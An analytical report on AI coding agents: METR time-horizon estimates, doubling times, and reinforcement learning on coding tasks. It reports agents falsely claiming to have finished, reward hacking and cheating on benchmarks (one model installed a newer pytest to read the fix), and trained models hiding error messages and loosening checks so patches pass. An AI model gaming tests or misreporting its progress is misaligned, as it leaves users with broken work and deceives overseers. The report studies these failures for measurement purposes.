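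Agents often claimed to have finished too soon. The benchmark's harness checks each claim and sends the agent back to work if the claim is wrong. Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes, although it needed a median of 24 minutes on the tasks it solved. On tasks it never solved, it made an average of 24 claims. In most coding sessions, the first of these would have ended the run and left the user with unfinished work. Across all models, 92% of claims came from attempts that never succeeded. A failing attempt can produce dozens of claims, while a successful one needs only one correct claim, so the 92% figure is not the chance that a first claim is false.

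Li and colleagues also measured each attempt's score every 30 minutes. The average rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end, so agents often kept making progress on tasks they didn't finish. In 65 attempts, the final score was more than 0.05 below an earlier one. Most of these attempts were at games or puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position.

Failed attempts cost more than successful ones because agents usually kept trying until time ran out. At list prices, Astra's attempts cost an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it didn't. These estimates ignore the discounts developers give for processing the same text repeatedly, so the real costs would be lower.

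### A long task is not necessarily an open-ended one

Rebuilding gotree might take a person four months, but the task is only partly open-ended. The agent has to choose the method, while the original program determines exactly what the new one should print. MirrorCode is therefore good evidence about jobs such as rewriting an old program in a new language. Someone building a new product has no original to compare it with, and also has to decide what the program should do.

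A task can be long in several ways. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, distinguish between the amount of work in a task and how much each step depends on the ones before it. Renaming a hundred unrelated items is a lot of work, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the rest. Changing how a program stores its data may take fewer steps, but each step relies on the earlier ones being right.

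A low success rate on long tasks may only reflect the number of steps that can go wrong, so it doesn't show that agents are especially weak at long work. An agent that makes each of four independent repairs correctly 80% of the time will get all four right in 41% of attempts (0.8⁴). If an agent can't recover from mistakes and gets each step right 98% of the time, it can complete about 34 steps half the time. At 99%, it can complete about 69. Halving the error rate on each step doubles the length of task the agent can manage, so steady improvement on short tasks can look like a sudden improvement on long ones.

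If the agent in this example completed all four repairs in only 10% of attempts, something besides ordinary errors would be going wrong. Peng and colleagues measure the difference as the natural logarithm of the expected success rate divided by the actual rate, here ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. A value of zero would mean ordinary errors explain the failures. A positive value means the agent does worse on the full task than its results on the separate steps predict, but it doesn't identify the cause.

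One possible reason is that agents have to work with their own earlier mistakes. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they continued from their own previous changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. An agent building a whole program always has to continue from its own earlier work, which makes the near-perfect copy of gotree more impressive.

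*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* provides some evidence that the specification matters separately from length, because its tasks share a time limit and, for most models, a harness. In the 30 reconstruction tasks, agents get six examples of what the finished tool should do, and the grader tests it on three hidden ones. Astra solved 24 of these 30 tasks but only 13 of the other 47. Of the 24 tasks that no model solved, 20 were among those 47, and 12 of those 20 asked the agent to repair a broken analysis program without telling it what the faults were.

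The difference between 80% and 28% is too large to be chance, but the specification may not be the only cause. Astra needed a median of only 26 minutes for the reconstructions it solved, so they may involve less work. The other 47 tasks are also a mixed group, and the chess task would be hard for any agent, however precise its instructions.

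## Measuring progress by the length of task an agent can finish

A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard can track only a few generations of models, because early models fail nearly all the tasks and later ones pass nearly all of them. METR's time horizon covers a longer period because it measures every task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it, from a few seconds to many hours.

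### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks that a program could score. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify the shell script among four files. A nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

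Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues set the human time for each task as the geometric mean of the durations of successful attempts, so successes in one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. Each model attempted each task about eight times.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time of the task, t:

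p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The fit picks the values of h and b that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, b, determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. (METR uses natural logarithms, which makes its slopes 1.44 times as large as b.)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.56. A 4-hour task is one halving below the horizon, so the model succeeds at it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.56), or 64%. The probability is 75% for a 2-hour task and 36% for a 16-hour task. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. Solving b × log₂(h/t) = ln 4, or about 1.39, gives an 80% horizon of about 1.4 hours, between a fifth and a sixth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50%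 horizons for the models they tested.

An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 8 hours, not to how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again after it fails a two-hour task may therefore not help.

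### From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then remeasured some older models. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes, all of which predate a correction METR made in March.

| Model | First suite | Enlarged suite | Interval, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
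| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The March correction removed a penalty on steep slopes that had made every fitted curve a little too shallow. METR found that this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. Claude Opus 4.6 has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, so the change of method makes its lead over the 320 minutes in the table look smaller than it is. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

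Several doubling times for the horizon are in circulation, and they differ mainly in which models and tasks they cover.

| Doubling time | Models | Tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (about 7 months) | 2019 to early 2025 | first suite | 3.4 times |
| 196 days | 2019 to late 2025 | enlarged suite, with older estimates for the earliest models | 3.6 times |
| 131 days (about 4 months) | since 2023 | enlarged suite | 6.9 times |
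| 89 days | since 2024 | enlarged suite | 17 times |

The correction can't have changed these figures much, because a 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and the horizons in the table double six and a half times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. On the first suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Both were about a fifth shorter on the enlarged suite because GPT-4's measured horizon fell and GPT-5's rose, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

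The 89-day figure is the weakest of the four because it comes from at most eleven models and METR gives no interval for it. The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 or 6 minutes in 2024, so a trend that starts that year includes this easier range, which may explain part of the trend's speed.

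Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. A doubling time of about four months seems to fit the period since 2023 best, and seven months fits the longer history.

### Why the measure reached its ceiling

Even the enlarged suite has no task longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the long tasks, its success rate falls to 50% near or beyond the end of the data, so its estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon already ran from under 3 hours to over 12.

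METR demonstrated the problem by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The failures on these short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one.

A handful of tasks can matter just as much. Without the tasks METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop comes from four machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5, including one that Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always passed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at making programs run better, which these tasks require.

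Cheating affects the estimates more than any of this. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR searches its runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before METR changes any scores.

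An invented example shows how the choice of rule can move the horizon so far. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. We can draw METR's curve through these two points under each rule:

| Treatment of cheating | Success at 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | 8.5 hours |
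| Attempt left out | 50% | 16 hours |
| Counts as success | 60% | 50 hours |

The agent behaves the same way in all three rows. The gap is so wide because the curve is shallow enough that a 20-point change in the success rate moves the 50% point by more than two doublings.

Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible rule for measuring how often an agent does the job. It may understate the model's ability, since some of the cheating attempts might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had been closed. A large gap between the estimates means that the agent's successes on long tasks need checking.

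*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of the software business, follows METR's rule and leaves models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours out of its trend line because those estimates are unreliable. As a result, the line can't show whether progress among the strongest models has slowed or sped up.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR responded with harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented its new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

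Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon doubled about 1.7 times between Opus 4.6 in February and Astra in September, or about once every four months. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different task suites, but it shows no sign of a slowdown.

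Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. When METR compared estimates for its older tasks with the times people actually took, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. With that accuracy, a task estimated at 40 hours could take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours, and estimates for week-long projects may well be less accurate.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Faisal reports that METR still rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". The bar apparently did not require a design to be useful to the researchers. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

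These tasks are closer to open-ended engineering than any in the older suites, because nobody can write down the correct answer beforehand. METR has too few of them to estimate how quickly models are improving. A week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed at a week of work whose result somebody has to judge.

### What the horizon measures in real work

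METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most paid work, because they come with complete instructions, an automatic scorer and no coworkers to consult. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or its environment changed during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their success rates on messier and tidier tasks rose at similar speeds, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

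This evidence is some reason to trust the trend more than the level, but it covers models only up to early 2025, and even the messiest tasks in the suite were scored automatically.

The level also depends on whose time METR measures. Its contractors see each task for the first time, as a new employee or freelancer would. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

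This difference could explain part of the gap that Naam found between METR's chart and the AI companies' own records. He estimated current models' 80% horizons from their scores on a general index of AI capability, using the past relationship between that index and METR's results. His estimates were 33 times OpenAI's adjusted horizon, which was 16 minutes, and 41 times Google's, which was nine minutes. If OpenAI's task lengths are for researchers who know the code, familiarity could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of about 2 to 7 to other causes. Naam allows for a tenfold difference and argues that the remaining gap is still large. He is probably right, but his estimates are projections. The last measured value on his version of METR's chart is 4 hours, for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

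Another objection is that the human times are unreliable. In the enlarged suite, 29% of the tasks have no usable human time and rely on an expert's estimate. Among the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. Even real timings vary a lot, and about 20% of individual attempts differ from a task's typical time by more than a factor of three.

Random errors of this kind probably make the longest horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times are too high. METR estimated that removing the noise would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though it considers this very uncertain. Ignoring failed human attempts makes horizons too short. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded, and a person who gave up after six hours doesn't count towards a task's human time. ErnestScribbler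 (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28–47%.

The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, even though a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every recorded time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, and the number of doublings between two models stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error depended on task length. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

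The time estimates can strongly affect the trend in other benchmarks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. SWE-bench's reviewers had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this made the easier tasks look too short, which would lower the older models' horizons and exaggerate the growth.

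Finally, a 50% success rate is too low for most practical purposes. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at almost the same speed, doubling every 204 days in the original study, compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to the gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by the length of its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Measured 80% horizons are shorter, at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so an agent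 fails some short tasks that people find easy.

### What a longer horizon does to a success rate

METR's formula also predicts how the success rate on a fixed set of tasks rises as the horizon grows. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal exp(b × log₂(h/t)), so each doubling of the horizon h multiplies the odds by e^b, whatever the task length t. This gives a rough test of whether the general trend could have produced Anthropic's rise from 26% to 76%.

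Suppose Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons are 17.4 and 3.1 hours, although the first is above METR's 16-hour limit. Their ratio is 5.6, or 2.49 doublings, so b is 1.39/2.49, or about 0.56, and each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 1.75. A success rate of 26% means odds of 0.35. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 1.5 times in six months, which raises the odds to 0.35 × 1.75^1.5, or 0.81, a success rate of 45%. Using Naam's figure of 4 hours for the 80% horizon gives 48%.

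We can check the conversion against OpenAI's internal record. Between March and October, success without help rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The longer tasks are about twice as long, and their odds of success were lower by a factor of 2.0 in March and 1.6 in October, close to the 1.75 in the illustration. Using the average of those two factors, the rise on the shorter tasks corresponds to about 1.8 doublings of the horizon in seven months and the rise on the longer tasks to about 2.2, or one doubling every three to four months.

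OpenAI's agents seem to have improved on real tasks of several hours about as fast as expected from METR's trend, although they started from a much lower level. Changes in what researchers delegate could have distorted both rises.

Anthropic's rise is harder to explain by growth in task length. Going from 26% to 76% multiplies the odds of success by 9. At a slope of 0.56 in log-odds per doubling of task length, that takes 3.9 doublings, or one every six to seven weeks. Even METR's fastest estimate of the doubling time, 89 days, would bring the success rate only to about 52%.

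The slope may be wrong for Anthropic's tasks. METR's curves are shallow partly because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and because the human times are noisy. If the problems in Anthropic's top tier are more alike, an improving model would start to pass many of them at about the same time. With a slope of 1 and a doubling time of 89 days, the success rate would reach about 73%. A slope of 1 would put the 80% horizon at about 40% of the 50% horizon, compared with the roughly 17% to 25% that Kwa and colleagues measured. A ratio that high is possible for a narrower set of tasks, but Anthropic has published nothing that would confirm it or rule it out.

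The tasks may also have become shorter, and halving a task's length raises the success rate as much as doubling the horizon does. At a slope of 0.56, shorter tasks would account for the whole difference only if the open-ended tasks in May were less than a fifth as long as those in November. A change that large seems unlikely, because the estimated value of sessions among Claude Code's outside users rose over roughly the same period. A shift towards problems that are easier to check, such as crashing jobs, could raise the success rate without making the tasks shorter.

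A lenient grader with fixed error rates would have made the rise look smaller, so grading errors can explain the difference only if their rates changed. That could have happened if engineers let more failures pass without correcting Claude.

Several moderate effects could together account for the missing 31 points. A slope of 0.8 and a doubling time of 89 days would raise the success rate to about 64%, and a change in the workload could produce the remaining 12 points. Anthropic's engineers may also have improved their instructions and tools in ways that METR's tests don't capture.

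## Training models on coding tasks with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is one likely cause of the rise in models' time horizons. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, and its developers adjust it to produce more attempts like those that scored well. The stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, and usually after fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked examples.

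*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes early attempts to apply reinforcement learning to software. SWE-RL rewarded a model for patches that resembled developers' actual patches, so a correct fix written differently could earn a lower reward. SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym provided large collections of repositories with runnable code, so that tests could determine the reward.

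### From a repository to a reward

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, explains how to turn software projects into training tasks. Many of the tasks come from pull requests, as in SWE-bench. If the linked issue describes the change well enough, it becomes the task description. Otherwise, a language model writes one from the official patch, with instructions to leave out details that would give away the solution. Xiaomi runs the tests with and without the official patch, and requires the results for each version to stay the same across eight reruns.

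A coding agent then attempts each task four times, and a second agent compares every patch with the request and with its test results. If a patch passed but looks wrong, or failed but looks right, Xiaomi reviews the task. OpenAI's engineers found the same faults in SWE-bench. Such faults do more harm in training than in a benchmark, where they only distort a score. For example, training on a test that requires a function name the request doesn't mention teaches the model to guess names.

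In each round of training, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about two thirds of which involve coding. This produces about 25,000 attempts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. After grading, the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make it more likely to produce the tokens in the better attempts. The adjusted model then makes the next round of attempts. This stage cost $2.6 million for Pro, the larger of Xiaomi's two models. Generating the attempts accounted for 44% of the cost, adjusting the parameters for another 44%, and grading for the rest.

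Coding suits reinforcement learning because tests can grade thousands of attempts with little effort, and public repositories contain a huge number of solved problems. A copy of a repository is also easy to reset for the next attempt. To train a model on the slow network from Anthropic's example, developers would have to recreate the same fault thousands of times and decide each time whether the agent had found the real cause.

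Tests don't prevent reward hacking, though. In one of Xiaomi's tasks, the model had to repair a fault in pytest, a Python testing tool. It installed a newer version of pytest and read the fix there. Xiaomi took the same precautions as benchmark designers and also had another agent search the prepared environments for leaks, which kept finding new ones through several rounds of cleaning. During training, graders confirmed cheating in fewer than 2% of attempts, not counting any they missed.

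### What a group of attempts teaches

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and passes twice. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A common method compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

A passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. Training then makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A rare success has more influence than a common one. If one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, and if seven had passed, each would have gotten +0.38.

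Every token the model generates in an attempt normally gets the same advantage, so training on a passing attempt also reinforces any wasted steps in it. Useful steps appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, so over thousands of groups of attempts the accidental reinforcement should largely cancel out.

If all eight attempts at a task pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If each attempt passes with probability q, this happens with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. At a pass rate of 50%, the probability is less than 1%. Mehta and colleagues calculate that it is 43% at a pass rate of 10% and 66% at 5%. It is also 43% at a pass rate of 90%, so as a model improves, its developers eventually have to find harder tasks.

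Partial credit makes hard tasks more useful. Mehta and colleagues reward an attempt with the share of requested behaviours it gets right, so one that satisfies 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25. But an attempt that breaks anything that worked before earns nothing, even if it satisfies all 12 checks, so an agent can't gain by breaking old features to add new ones. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes another method, ContextRL, for groups in which every attempt fails. ContextRL uses the official solution to write a report on the model's mistakes, and the report helps the model produce a correct answer. The model then trains on that answer without the report.

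Chen and colleagues found across the research they surveyed that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as the number of steps in a task grows. If an attempt fails after 500 steps, the training software receives the same zero whether the agent misread the request at the start or made a typing error at the end.

### Rewards for work that tests can't grade

Training on tests alone can make a model worse at whatever the tests don't measure. Xiaomi's audits found that models trained this way increasingly hid error messages, loosened checks on input and added code for situations that might never arise. These changes can help a patch pass the tests, and they could help explain why Claude Opus 4's higher test scores in METR's study came with almost no increase in mergeable patches.

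The solution in *MiMo-V2.6* is to have a model judge rank the passing patches by criteria such as how well they follow the project's conventions and whether they make unnecessary changes. Xiaomi doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so in a group with two passes out of eight, each pass starts with an advantage of +0.75. If the judge gives the better patch a weight of 1 and the worse one a weight of 0.5, the formula redistributes the same total of 1.5 as +1.0 and +0.5. Failing patches keep their −0.25 however well written they are.

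For some tasks that the model usually passes, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by two rubric scores, one for the solution and one for how the agent worked. A patch that passes and scores 0.9 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.72. Because passing attempts can get different rewards, the model can learn even from a group of attempts that all pass.

In both methods, whether an attempt earns any reward still depends on tests. More open-ended work often has no such tests. Xiaomi grades office tasks with lists of yes-or-no criteria, some of which a language model judges, and grades website designs partly by comparing them with each other. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes training a model with both rewards from tests and a rubric that the model applies to its own output.

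A judge's mistakes then become part of the training. If the judge in the earlier group of eight accepts one of the six failures because it ends with a confident summary, the group has three apparent passes, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. The bad attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, while that of the two good ones falls from +1.73 to +1.29. If this happens regularly, the model learns to write confident summaries. Advani's results suggest that judges do have this weakness.

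Chen and colleagues also warn that the signals used to train agents may rest on the same assumptions as those used to evaluate them. This would affect Anthropic's 76% if judges similar to the one that grades its engineers' sessions had helped to train Claude. Each new model would have learned a little more about what such a judge marks as success, and the judge's error rate would have changed over time in a way that exaggerated the rise.

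### The same model before and after

The best evidence of what reinforcement learning adds is the same model's scores on the same benchmark before and after it. Xiaomi published such scores for its own models. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks, with no other training between the two scores.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Change in points |
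|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | DeepSWE 1.1 | 58.4% | 72.6% | +14.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | DeepSWE 1.1 | 48.7% | 65.7% | +17.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | DeepSWE 1.1 | 26.5% | 43.4% | +16.9 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | +4.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | +7.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | +20.0 |

SWE-Marathon tasks require building complete systems, which may take an agent several hours. There are only 20 tasks, so the last row shows a rise from one success to five. Each Kimi score comes from a single run. The public leaderboard lists the original Kimi model at 31.0% on DeepSWE, and Mehta and colleagues use that figure to calculate their headline gain of 12.4 points. The table uses the lower score from their own run of the original model because that run had the same settings as the later one.

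Surge AI built the training tasks and benefits if they work, but there is good evidence that the rise is real. Mehta and colleagues collected the tasks before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4 and SWE-Marathon came out, and found no overlap with any of the benchmarks. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench 3. Xiaomi's gains also carried over to harnesses the model hadn't trained with. In a separate experiment, the average DeepSWE score in three such harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, rose from about 50% to 66%.

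In all three DeepSWE comparisons, training roughly doubled the odds of success. The odds at Anthropic rose ninefold, which is a little more than three doublings. Anthropic released three more models between Opus 4.5 in November and May, when the success rate was 76%, so a doubling with each release would account for about all of the rise. This comparison is rough, because training may affect success on Anthropic's open-ended problems very differently from success on DeepSWE tasks.

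Much of the improvement seems to come from finishing work that the model could already nearly do. Before training, Kimi's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. In one task with 20 requirements, Kimi built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them where the request specified and passed. In the pairs of attempts that Mehta and colleagues read, the trained model was also better at testing what the user had asked for rather than what it had built.

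According to earlier research that Mehta and colleagues cite, mostly on reasoning problems, reinforcement learning largely makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of five might come to solve it in four out of five without learning to do anything new. That is a large improvement for someone who runs an agent only once on a task. It would raise pass@1 considerably but hardly change the share of tasks the model solves at least once in many attempts.

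### Gains from the earlier stages of training

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the progress from one generation of models to the next. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0% on DeepSWE, and its successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 71.9% after all its training. If Xiaomi tested both models under the same conditions, the new one was already 39 points ahead before its reinforcement learning began. By then it had gone through long additional training on records of agents at work, followed by a short stage of fine-tuning.

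Xiaomi fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model with 9 billion parameters, on data generated by MiMo and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can be seen separately in this model.

| Benchmark | Original | After imitating MiMo | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0% | 44.6% | 47.6% |
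| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0% | 37.1% | 52.8% |

Imitation contributed most of the gain on SWE-bench Pro, and reinforcement learning contributed most on the other two benchmarks. However, the model that the small model imitated had presumably been trained with reinforcement learning. Models can copy a skill that another model learned by trial and error with a fraction of the compute, so a gain from imitation may depend on earlier reinforcement learning in another model.

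Most releases combine so many changes that their effects can't be separated. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.7 Code. The model also has a design that gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing as Kimi K2's, and it went through further reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, combines a less compute-intensive way of processing long texts with a faster system for training agents.

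The same problem applies to Claude and GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI compare finished models when they publish success rates for their engineers' work. To estimate how much reinforcement learning contributed, outsiders would need scores for the same model before and after that training. They would also need to know how much computing and what kinds of tasks and graders went into each stage.

### Will progress slow as reinforcement learning gets more expensive?

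Some observers expect the fast progress since 2024 to be temporary. Developers initially spent very little on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total budgets. Once that spending is a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute, and that each year total training compute grows fourfold while compute for reinforcement learning grows fortyfold. Reinforcement learning would take 10% of the total after one year and all of it after two, so from then on it could grow only fourfold a year. If each tenfold increase in that compute adds the same number of points to a benchmark score, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning would then fall by more than 60%.

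Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also thinks the returns are poor. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well, so developers must also pay for more tokens every time somebody uses the model. He accepts that models improve somewhat when answer length is fixed, but thinks this improvement is too small to drive progress. A paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's results that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in training would then improve results half as much as a tenfold increase in computing per answer. Starting from the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent, a 10,000-fold increase in training would cost $26 billion.

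One reason for low returns is that a model learns little from each attempt, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a pass-or-fail task that takes a million tokens gives the model less than one bit of information. Xiaomi's attempts were shorter, but at one bit each, its 25,000 attempts per round still yield only 7 to 9 bits per million tokens.

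But a few bits can be very valuable to a model that already knows most of what it needs. Kimi's training used about 14,000 attempts. Even at several bits per partial score, the rewards contained only around ten kilobytes of information, yet the DeepSWE score rose by 17 points.

The coding results also give mixed support to Ord's claim about longer reasoning. Xiaomi's models generally used more tokens as they improved. But the median length of Kimi's attempts on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98, even as it finished more tasks. Each step could have become longer, but Kimi probably didn't improve just by working longer.

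Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues against Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so the expense of longer answers may not last, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. The available research is also mostly about subjects other than coding. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a blog post, discusses a promising method that uses small training runs to predict where the performance of large ones will level off, but its developers tested it on one set of maths problems and mostly on one small model.

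In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord writes that the growth of pretraining had stalled. This premise also looks weaker than it did, because Kimi K3 is much larger than its predecessors and most of MiMo's improvement on DeepSWE came before reinforcement learning. Both developers may have been catching up with methods that American companies already used, so this isn't strong evidence about the leading models.

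The 2026 results show no clear slowdown. The time horizon still seemed to be doubling about every four months in September, and success rates on OpenAI's internal tasks kept rising until October. But according to the argument about budgets, progress should slow only once reinforcement learning is a large share of spending, and the leading developers may not have reached that point.

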